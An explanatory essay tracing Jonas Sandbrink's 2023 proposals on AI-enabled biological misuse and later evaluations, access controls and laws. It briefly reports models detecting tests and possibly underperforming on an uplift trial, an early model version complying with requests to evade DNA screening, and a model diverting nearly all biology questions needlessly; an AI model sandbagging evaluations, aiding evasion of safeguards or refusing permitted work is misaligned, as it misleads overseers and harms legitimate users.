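# Jonas Sandbrink's policy recommendations on AI and biological misuse, and what governments and AI companies later did

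## What Sandbrink proposed in 2023, and how the proposals changed within six months

Biosecurity is the work of keeping dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins away from people who would use them as weapons, and of limiting the damage if that fails. Much of the science involved is "dual-use", meaning the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. Influenza researchers, for example, build viruses from their genetic sequences to improve vaccines and treatments, but someone could use the same skill to cause harm. Governments have long tried to manage this risk with export controls, laboratory rules and treaties. When chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT spread in 2023, people also began to worry that AI might provide expertise that had been hard to get.

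On 24 June 2023 Jonas Sandbrink, a doctoral researcher at the University of Oxford, posted a paper online that divided concerns about AI and biological misuse into two parts and proposed remedies for each. He had worked on vaccine technologies and the epidemiology of infectious disease before turning to security. A European Leadership Network biography, which describes him as still pursuing his doctorate, also lists periods advising the UK Cabinet Office and Google DeepMind. Oxford's archive gives 11 November 2023 as the deposit date for his thesis (Sandbrink, 2023).

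### Two kinds of tool, two kinds of danger

A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4 in 2023, is an AI system that learns mainly from text and can answer questions, give instructions and operate other tools. Sandbrink also included smaller models for scientific work and programs that use an LLM to plan and run experiments. He used the term "biological design tool" (BDT) for a system that learns from biological data and helps users design proteins or other biological agents. For example, RFdiffusion proposes new protein structures. It can't explain how a laboratory works, but it can do things with proteins that no chatbot of the time could.

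Sandbrink's central claim was that large language models (LLMs) and biological design tools (BDTs) help different people. He argued that LLMs mostly give more people access to what is already possible. They explain technical subjects to people who lack the training, help them when they get stuck, and might eventually do parts of the research themselves. In his view, BDTs mostly increase the worst harm that anyone could cause, because they help experts make something new.

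He drew this as a figure with four cells, one for each combination of having or lacking LLMs and BDTs. With neither, a small number of skilled people can do serious harm, up to some ceiling. LLMs alone bring more people near that ceiling without raising it. If only BDTs are available, the ceiling rises, but only for the few who know how to use them. The combination of both troubled him most, because an LLM could let people use the specialist tools through plain language and so bring the higher ceiling within reach of many more people.

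Both halves of the claim are open to doubt. The half about LLMs depends on how far explanations can replace hands-on practice. Sandbrink cited two works on this question: Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a book about how problems of expertise and organisation have held weapons programmes back, and Erika DeBenedictis's newsletter post "Language is not enough". If most of the difficulty lies in practical skill and running a team well, an LLM that explains things better removes less of it than one might think. On biological design tools (BDTs), Sandbrink conceded that design is only part of the job, and that the tools help less with the engineering problems of large-scale production and delivery. He also expected the line between LLMs and BDTs to blur as developers combined them.

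Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher who builds machine-learning tools for biological design, was less worried about the timing. Science|Business quoted him at the time as saying that both kinds of system were still "some way off" enabling people to create pandemics. He nevertheless recommended caution, pointing out that people had thought nuclear weapons were impossible until they suddenly became possible.

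### How the remedies followed from the risks

In June, Sandbrink based his recommendations on whom LLMs help, which is people with moderate skills and means. He thought controlling access might work well against them, because they may be acting opportunistically and are unlikely to get around a decent barrier. Few companies could afford to train the best models, so any rule would apply to only a few developers. He acknowledged a weakness in this approach, which was that openly available models were often only a few months behind the leading ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the trained parameters, with which anyone can run the model and alter it), no one can put the restrictions back. His argument for controlling access therefore also implied that powerful LLMs should not be openly released.

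Sandbrink also wanted governments to act quickly, because training a large model takes months and a lot of money. Developers therefore settle much of what the next generation will be like long before the public sees it, and a government that waits for the finished product will be too late to influence those decisions.

The same reasoning implies that access controls do little against misuse of BDTs, because someone capable of engineering a pathogen with one already has training and resources, and quite possibly a legitimate job that provides access to the tool. Sandbrink put more hope in intelligence services and the police, since a sophisticated project goes through repeated rounds of designing, building and testing, which leave traces. Against states, he looked to norms, a way of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (the treaty that bans these weapons), and better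 methods for identifying who was behind an attack.

He still thought it worth exploring restricted access for a subset of BDTs, partly because of the fourth cell of his figure. He also argued that if unrestricted open publication became normal for general-purpose design tools, governments would find it much harder to introduce controls later, when the risks might be clearer. He noted that many of these tools come from academic groups without the money to run a controlled service, and suggested that a publicly maintained platform might do it for them.

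Sandbrink wanted governments to mandate a baseline of gene synthesis screening, in which companies that sell synthetic DNA check both the sequence and the customer. A harmful design has to be physically made before it can be used, and for many people this means ordering synthetic DNA from a company. Screening therefore applies regardless of which kind of AI tool was used earlier. Sandbrink also wanted screening methods to improve so that they would detect dangerous functions as well as familiar sequences.

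### From June to December

Sandbrink last revised the paper on 23 December 2023, just under six months after he first posted it. The revision still separates large language models (LLMs) from biological design tools (BDTs), and it keeps his most severe forecast, that BDTs may make possible pandemic pathogens "substantially worse than anything seen to date". The two versions differ in their policy recommendations.

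| Subject | June 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from LLMs | Requires "urgent and substantial action" | Largely speculative; Sandbrink asks for evidence |
| Evaluation of models before release | Outside auditors test for dangerous capabilities, and a mandate gives developers a reason to remove them | Independent evaluations "could help" people understand capabilities and safeguards |
| Open release of powerful LLMs | Developers keep the models closed and protect the weights | Restricted access is an option to weigh against the benefits of openness |
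| Identity checks on users | AI lab assistants could authenticate users and ask for proof of safety review before sensitive work | A question for discussion |
| Access to BDTs | Structured access is worth exploring for a risky subset | Again an option to weigh against the benefits of openness |
| Screening of gene synthesis orders | Governments set a mandatory baseline, and screening methods advance along with design tools | Still mandatory; universal and "enhanced" screening is "essential" |

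The row on evaluations shows a change in purpose as well as a softer verb. In June, evaluations were meant to keep models with dangerous capabilities from reaching the public. The mandate mattered because a developer who knows that a test is coming will clean up the training data and train the model to refuse. By December, evaluations were more a way to tell people what a model can do. A government could act on the December wording by funding research into good tests, but to act on the June wording it would have had to require testing.

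Still, the reversal was smaller than it may seem. Sandbrink had ended the June version by writing that it was uncertain how and how much AI would worsen biological risks, and had asked for research to find out. His June proposals on BDTs and AI lab assistants already used "could" and "may" often. His position changed most on general-purpose LLMs, where he had been most confident in June. On these models, he went from wanting action despite uncertainty to wanting the uncertainty reduced first, and these positions, though both reasonable, lead to different laws.

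Screening DNA orders is the exception. The case for it can hold even if the cases for the other proposals weaken, because it doesn't depend on how dangerous LLMs are, though this may not have been Sandbrink's reasoning. AI strengthens the case, but a company selling DNA should know what it is selling and to whom regardless. The US government published guidance on this in 2010, well before anyone worried about chatbots.

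Some of the June measures were missing entirely from the December proposals. In June, Sandbrink had written that developers of BDTs "should be required" to review their work for possible misuse before, during and after development. He had wanted stronger intelligence and law enforcement to catch sophisticated groups, and stronger norms against all biological weapons, including those that do not harm humans. He had also suggested that developers and governments consider red lines, meaning capabilities too dangerous to global security for anyone to build.

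Because of these omissions, Sandbrink's December proposals address the risk from BDTs much less fully than his June proposals did, though he still held that BDTs would expand what sophisticated actors can do. Most of the measures he dropped were aimed at those actors, and he had explained in June why access controls would not stop them. Screening helps somewhat, since even an expert may need to buy DNA, but it helps less against a state, which can make its own.

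### The argument in public

Sandbrink did not steadily soften his warnings in the months between the two versions. In August 2023 he wrote about the subject for a general audience in the online magazine Vox, opening with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which later attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. In 1990 the cult sprayed a liquid around Tokyo that was meant to contain botulinum toxin, but killed nobody. The attack may have failed because the group lacked some basic knowledge of microbiology, and Sandbrink suggested that with a tool like ChatGPT it might have avoided this and other mistakes. He asked whether people would then remember the summer of 1990 for possibly the worst bioterrorist attack in history.

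The example proves less than it seems to. As Sandbrink wrote in the same passage, it is unclear whether the cult ever had a strain of the bacterium that produces the toxin, and the attack failed for other reasons as well. A chatbot that corrected one misunderstanding would not have removed the other obstacles. The case shows that a lack of knowledge could be what stops an attack, but experiments are needed to find out how often it is.

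In November 2023, Semafor's *AI assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* cited "an Oxford University researcher who claimed that 'ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy'". The claim was the headline of the Vox piece, whose text was more qualified. Semafor also cited similar concerns from OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and July testimony to Congress by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The White House had just issued an executive order that dealt with the subject. Sandbrink's December revision therefore came after governments had begun to act, though it would be guesswork to say that their actions led to it.

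### Where the ideas came from

Few of the individual measures Sandbrink proposed in June 2023 were new, and he credited his sources. "Structured access", or offering a model only through an interface its developer controls, comes from a 2022 paper by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane. The case for testing models for dangerous capabilities comes largely from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Shevlane and colleagues, some of them at leading AI companies, had published a month earlier. OpenAI had already brought in outsiders to probe GPT-4 before its release. To judge when restricting capabilities is justified, Sandbrink drew on Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell, who consider whether a restriction would greatly reduce risk while doing little to hinder beneficial uses. Anderljung also commented on Sandbrink's manuscript.

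Companies that sell synthetic DNA were already checking both sequences and customers. Sandbrink's contribution was to extend this approach to AI lab assistants, because most of their users, like most DNA customers, have good reasons for asking about dangerous things. Under what he called "differentiated access", users would get different capabilities depending on who they are and what they need. He also saw a fairness problem, because researchers outside the main Western institutions might find it harder to prove who they are. The idea of structured access for biological tools in particular goes back to a 2022 article on open science that he wrote with J. A. Smith.

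Another group had also made two of Sandbrink's three main proposals before he did. On 16 June 2023, eight days before he posted his paper, Axios' *Another AI threat* reported on work by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt. They recommended that third parties evaluate LLMs before release, that developers remove harmful concepts from training data, and that all DNA made by synthesis companies be verifiably screened. Sandbrink's paper cites theirs. His contribution was mainly to distinguish which danger comes from which tool, who is likely to exploit it, and which remedy might work against that person.

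Because Sandbrink's proposals drew on earlier work, a later government rule that resembles them is weak evidence that anyone read his paper. A government that orders outside testing of AI models, for example, may have got the idea from Sandbrink, from the MIT group, from Shevlane and his colleagues, or from what OpenAI had done with GPT-4. His advisory work for the Cabinet Office and Google DeepMind makes influence there a bit more plausible, but showing it would require more direct evidence, such as a citation or an official's account.

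Four questions mostly settle whether later policy resembles what Sandbrink proposed. The first is whether the measure is compulsory. In June he argued for compulsory testing and screening, but in December only for compulsory screening, so a voluntary testing scheme falls short of his June proposals but is consistent with his December ones. The second is who does the checking. He wanted outsiders to evaluate models, so a company's evaluation of its own models does not meet his proposal. The third is what the measure covers. A rule for the largest LLMs leaves out openly published models below its threshold and nearly all BDTs, and if a screening rule binds only some sellers of DNA, customers can try the others. The fourth is whether the measure meets his technical requirements. He asked for evaluations that test safeguards as well as capabilities, user checks that look at evidence of safety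 review as well as identity, and screening that can eventually recognise a dangerous function in a sequence nobody has seen before.

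## Testing language models before release

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and checking how well its safeguards work before the public can use it. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-4, and Sandbrink wanted it to become routine, with outside auditors running the tests. The auditors would give the model questions and tasks, some about the steps involved in making a biological weapon, and the developer would have to address any problems they found.

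In his December revision, Sandbrink asks less of governments than in the June version but says more about how to test models. The revision pairs structured tests with red-teaming, in which experts play the part of a malicious user and follow up whatever looks promising. Red-teaming can uncover unexpected problems, but it is a poor way to tell whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's. Structured tests give every model the same questions, so the scores are comparable, but they only find what their designers thought to ask about.

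Auditors would also test the safeguards. A model may refuse to give dangerous instructions that it is capable of giving, but the refusal offers little protection if a persistent user can get around it with further prompts. Auditors would also test the model with added tools, such as scientific software, and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Either can give a model abilities it lacked when the developer released it. Sandbrink had worried in June that someone might fine-tune a harmless-looking open model until it could instruct people in biological misuse.

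Finally, auditors would measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the internet alone. In June Sandbrink had cited an exercise in which students without scientific training used LLMs for an hour and obtained information about potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise had no control group using only a search engine. Sandbrink thought such a group would probably have found less. He may well have been right, but without one the exercise could not measure how much the LLMs added to what the students could have found by searching.

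### Why Sandbrink wanted a mandate and private questions

Sandbrink expected much of the benefit of compulsory testing to come before any test was run, because developers would have a reason to make their models safer. Besides changing the training, a developer might add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan questions and answers for harmful content, or monitor series of questions for suspicious patterns. If testing is optional, a developer can skip these measures and save money.

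In June, Sandbrink thought the details of the test questions should probably stay private. Otherwise, a developer could train its model to refuse those questions but still answer similar ones, and the model would pass without being any safer. But keeping the questions private also prevents other researchers from checking the test.

Models often detect that they are being tested. This problem has grown since 2023, and keeping the test questions secret doesn't solve it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises the possibility that a model that recognises an uplift trial will perform below its ability, and that this explains a dip in the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

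### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with chatbots blocked. The LLMs were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and the people who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

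Only nine people finished the three core tasks, four with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without, but even that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with LLMs hindering people a little or more than doubling their success rate.

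The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that LLMs don't help. The trial does provide evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months.

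Work done entirely on computers had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Four of the task sets also had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and the novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of them. The obvious explanation for the difference from the laboratory trial is that chatbots can supply knowledge but not manual skill. The trial participants' ratings seem to fit this explanation, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

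Clumsy laboratory work explains at best part of this result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the LLM group's transcripts and notebooks. In one task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, a step that could be done at a desk. The original analysis found that 56 people had asked for the correct materials but only 12 had succeeded, which suggested that the rest had made mistakes at the bench. The notebooks showed that many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

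Those 29 may have been the more able participants, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than the 41% suggests. But the chatbots gave bad advice on a question that required only knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could well find more uplift.

That is a reason to expect newer models to help more, but it doesn't show that they do. Test scores don't show it either. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, yet the people using it and competing models still mostly failed. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would show whether they help more.

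### Do such trials overstate or understate the danger?

Critics can argue that a trial like this overstates or understates what a real attacker could do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, with all the materials on an inventory list, and the organisers had simplified some of the work. A real attacker would have to do the full work, obtain the equipment and avoid detection, so success in the trial overstates what such a person could do. The trial may also understate it, because participants could not study at home and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. A determined attacker would have more than eight weeks and would presumably learn to use the tools properly.

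The control group addresses part of the first complaint. Both groups had the same well-stocked laboratory, so the laboratory can't explain a difference between them. But comparing the groups can't show how much that difference matters to someone who has no laboratory.

The second complaint is harder to answer. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, conceded in a post about running the trial that nobody yet knows whether such studies overestimate or underestimate real effects. It suggests treating them as one source of evidence among several and repeating them about every six months, with quicker tests for each new model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some well-known biology benchmarks.

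METR also recommends collecting predictions beforehand. Here, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without LLMs and 27% with them, overestimating both the novices' ability and the chatbots' usefulness. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' estimates of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They also thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future study found fivefold uplift.

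A more basic objection is that novices may be the wrong people to study. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist. Sandbrink thought LLMs would mainly help less skilled people, and if he was right, trials should study novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. That seems sensible, but METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

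### Companies testing their own models

The leading AI companies now routinely test their models for biological danger, under rules they wrote themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, and it can reach "Critical" by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 also had two, one for significantly helping people with basic technical training and one for substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 had one, for significantly helping an actor with few resources to cause mass casualties. A model that crosses a threshold is supposed to get stronger safeguards.

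OpenAI's two levels look a lot like the two dangers Sandbrink separated. He linked the higher ceiling of harm mainly to biological design tools, but the companies now test general-purpose LLMs for both dangers.

The companies' frameworks fall short of Sandbrink's proposal on who checks the models. Each company sets its own threshold, decides whether its model has crossed it, and can change the rules later. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. The publication Transformer reported in early 2026 that Anthropic still hadn't done so, although its models had already reached the third level.

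Companies also choose what to compare a model with. OpenAI's High threshold is measured against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, which is close to Sandbrink's internet baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus on paper, some with Beam and some with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, which is a reasonable question. But if every developer compares its model only with a rival's latest one, each release can seem to add little danger even as the total keeps growing.

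OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the document in which OpenAI reports its safety tests of the model, has separate sets of evaluations for the High and Critical biological thresholds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated both versions of the model, Astra and Sol, as High.

Some of the newer tests measure whether a model can do research, which is closer to what an expert would want from it than a novice. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picked out three exploratory ones. The first uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The second grades new methods that the model devises for computational biology. In the third, an outside firm, Sequitur Research, measured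 how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out by itself, with harmless organisms as stand-ins. The unpublished results serve a similar purpose to Sandbrink's secret questions, because the model can't have memorised the answers. But 21 results is a small sample, and a simulation leaves out problems that occur in a real laboratory, such as spilled samples and dead cells.

Companies have turned to more unusual tests partly because the older ones have become less useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks thought to matter most for real risk. Developers could once point to a low score and call a model safe, but scores are now high, and Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.6 that it was "not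 sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

### Outside testing by agreement

GPT-6.2 Astra also went through testing much closer to Sandbrink's audit, carried out before release by the non-profit SecureBio. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access on 26 October, delivered early findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

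The testers had several versions of the same model, including one with its biological safeguards removed, so they could examine capabilities and safeguards separately, as Sandbrink had recommended. They found no distinct jump in capabilities over earlier models, though Astra scored about 61% on a virology test with an expert baseline of about 22%.

One of SecureBio's benchmarks contains requests for help getting past the checks that DNA companies run on orders. With the external classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every one. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so ordinary users would have had some protection anyway. But classifiers can fail, and OpenAI can switch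 them off for trusted customers.

This is a strong argument for outside testing. But OpenAI made the change after learning which benchmark the model had failed, so a perfect score on that benchmark afterwards can't show whether the fix also works on similar requests that aren't in it, as a new set of questions would. Sandbrink wanted private questions because of this problem.

Testers also have little time. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report. The novice trial ran for eight weeks, and METR noted that four new frontier models came out during that time.

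A model's behaviour can also change after launch. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes how SecureBio regularly runs 542 biology prompts on released models, because it found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. Sandbrink's June version had asked for testing before release and reporting of hazards afterwards, and results like these are a good argument for both.

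Governments also test models by agreement with AI companies. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested the biological abilities and safeguards of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The British institute still takes part in OpenAI's testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on the institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it.

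Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of real threats, which a non-profit usually can't. These arrangements still require the developer's consent, and the companies most worth testing may be the most likely to refuse.

### What the law has required

The first American attempt at a legal duty was President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. It left testing to the companies but required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their red-teaming, including whether a model made it easier to obtain biological weapons.

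The order applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, used about 10^24. The lower threshold therefore covered some BDTs, which almost every later AI law leaves out. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for regular reporting.

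The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, to evaluate them for serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act's requirement applies whether or not a company signs. Under the code, companies must consider chemical and biological risks, test what a capable misuser could get out of their models, and bring in independent outside evaluators. They can go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find anyone qualified. Even with those exceptions, this is the closest any law in force has come to what Sandbrink proposed in June 2023.

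California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A company can comply by reporting that none did, so the law does not require the audit Sandbrink wanted. It may still lead some companies to use outside evaluators, since few will want to report that they used none.

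Three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a stronger measure than the June paper's mandatory audit. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could presumably see a model long before launch. Sandbrink wanted governments to act at that early stage, though most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

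## Controlling who can use language models and biological design tools

After testing a model, a developer still has to decide who may use it and how. Publishing the weights lets anyone study the model and build on it, but the developer can't take the copies back. With structured access, people use the model through an interface, and the developer can refuse requests, record them or close a user's account. Differentiated access adds rules that depend on who the user is. If a hospital virologist and an anonymous stranger ask the same question about a dangerous virus, the virologist might get a full answer and the stranger a refusal.

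### Who might misuse the tools, and who builds them

In June 2023 Sandbrink argued that access control can work if likely misusers can't get around it and only a few developers have to apply it. He thought LLMs met both conditions, a view that later events only partly support.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The five cases don't show that anyone was building a weapon, because research that could support one may have a peaceful purpose. A scientist with a job at a real institute can pass an identity check, but structured access still helped because Anthropic could see what these users were doing and stop it. Anthropic couldn't have done either if they had been running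 a downloaded model.

Having few leading developers has helped control access less than one might hope. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on SecureBio's set of biology prompts, cites a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. Sandbrink had already described the lag as "a few months" in 2023. Four months gives defenders a little time to prepare, but anyone willing to wait can get a similar model without the restrictions. The estimate is for general ability, and the gap in biology may differ.

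The argument fits BDTs poorly on both counts. They mainly help people who already have training and may have lawful access to the tool anyway, and their developers are spread around the world. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a count of 1,107 AI biological tools across 76 countries, a broader category than BDTs, and developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, points out that the leading BDTs are fairly cheap to build, so a developer who dislikes one country's rules could move to another. Hundreds of research groups probably won't agree on common restrictions, though a handful of AI companies might.

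### Sandbrink's reasons for restricting some BDTs anyway

Sandbrink still thought structured access was worth exploring for a risky subset of BDTs, partly because he expected LLMs to make them easier to use. This has begun to happen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading AI companies, reports in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that LLM agents can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. OpenAI offers a free plugin that connects its models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. Running a tool on a computer is much easier than making the resulting design work in a laboratory, as the trial with 153 novices suggests, but Sandbrink's reason is still stronger than it was in 2023.

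An AI company could restrict its LLM instead of the BDT, by having it refuse to operate risky tools for unverified users. This would help even when the tool is freely available, but a user could switch to an open LLM. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers, public data and open software. If so, restricting a BDT would delay misuse more than prevent it.

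Sandbrink also thought that if unrestricted publication became normal for general-purpose BDTs, governments would find it much harder to step in later. Unrestricted publication has largely become normal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards. Many of these tools could do little harm and don't need safeguards, so the 3% figure makes the problem look worse than it is.

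The research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced an index of 57 leading AI biological tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that the index rated 13 of them "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be assessed case by case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, which works out to eight of the 13.

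It is too late to control access to those eight tools but not to their successors, and older tools matter less as better ones appear. But a government that acts now would be taking away a freedom developers are used to, which is the difficulty Sandbrink predicted.

Sandbrink also worried that people could use biological design tools to design harmful proteins that DNA synthesis companies' checks would miss. He suggested that tools able to produce working equivalents of controlled toxins and pathogens might need structured access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes a similar measure on a small scale. Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation restricted some of the data and tools from a study of this weakness, because people could have used them to get around the checks. Few people need those materials, so they were easy to restrict.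 General-purpose protein design tools are much harder to restrict because people developing medicines need them too.

### Identity, safety review and a public platform

Sandbrink suggested that users of AI lab assistants prove who they are. He suggested that anyone asking about controlled agents or experiments also show that the work had passed a biosafety and biosecurity review. Institutions use these reviews to decide whether their staff can do an experiment safely and whether someone could misuse it. He proposed similar checks for the most dangerous uses of biological design tools.

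Unlike a passport, a review shows that someone else at the institution knows about the work. A lone scientist with bad intentions would have to deceive colleagues or forge documents. The requirement would do little against a state weapons programme, which can approve its own experiments.

The public platform that Sandbrink suggested for academic developers would spare them from running these checks themselves.

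Carter and Butchello developed a much more detailed scheme of this kind for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Their framework sorts tools into four levels of risk. At each level, the checks depend on whether the user gets the whole model or only an interface to it.

| Risk of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an interface |
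|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The checks are looser for an interface because its host can watch for unusual use and cut people off. For a low-risk tool, an institutional email address might be enough. For the full version of a high-risk tool, the developer would check funding documents and perhaps contact a colleague who knows about the project. This is close to Sandbrink's proof of review, but Carter and Butchello note that DNA companies often go further for their riskiest orders by asking for a biosafety officer's signature.

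Their framework is voluntary, and developers would mostly rate their own tools, often without a biosecurity expert's help, but it covers the academic tools that rules for LLMs miss. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to such a platform for its own biological AI tools. Carter and Butchello still recommended in January 2026 that funders pay for new platforms. The people they interviewed expected these to be expensive, and some doubted that foreign scientists would trust one run by the American government.

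### The case for open release

Biologists have good reasons to dislike these controls. A scientist who wants to check a published result may need the model itself, and most journals and many funders require authors to make their data and tools openly available. Carter and Butchello reply that an interface can reach more people, since many biologists have neither the computers nor the programming skills to run a large model. They have a point about everyday use, but an interface doesn't help someone who wants to examine how the model works, so their framework allows full access for peer review and further development where possible.

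Access may also be unequal. People at rich, established institutions are more likely to have the usual signs of a legitimate researcher, such as publications and a well-known employer. Sandbrink had raised this problem in June. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees added that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear of losing funding or facing intimidation because of their research interests.

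Restrictions also hinder ordinary work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it diverted almost every biology question to an older, weaker model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company changed its filters in August and cut these diversions by about 85%, while still barring the model from riskier work such as virology. Anthropic had reason to be cautious, since its own tests had found that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. But if it could remove about 85% of the diversions and still consider the model safe, many of them were probably unnecessary.

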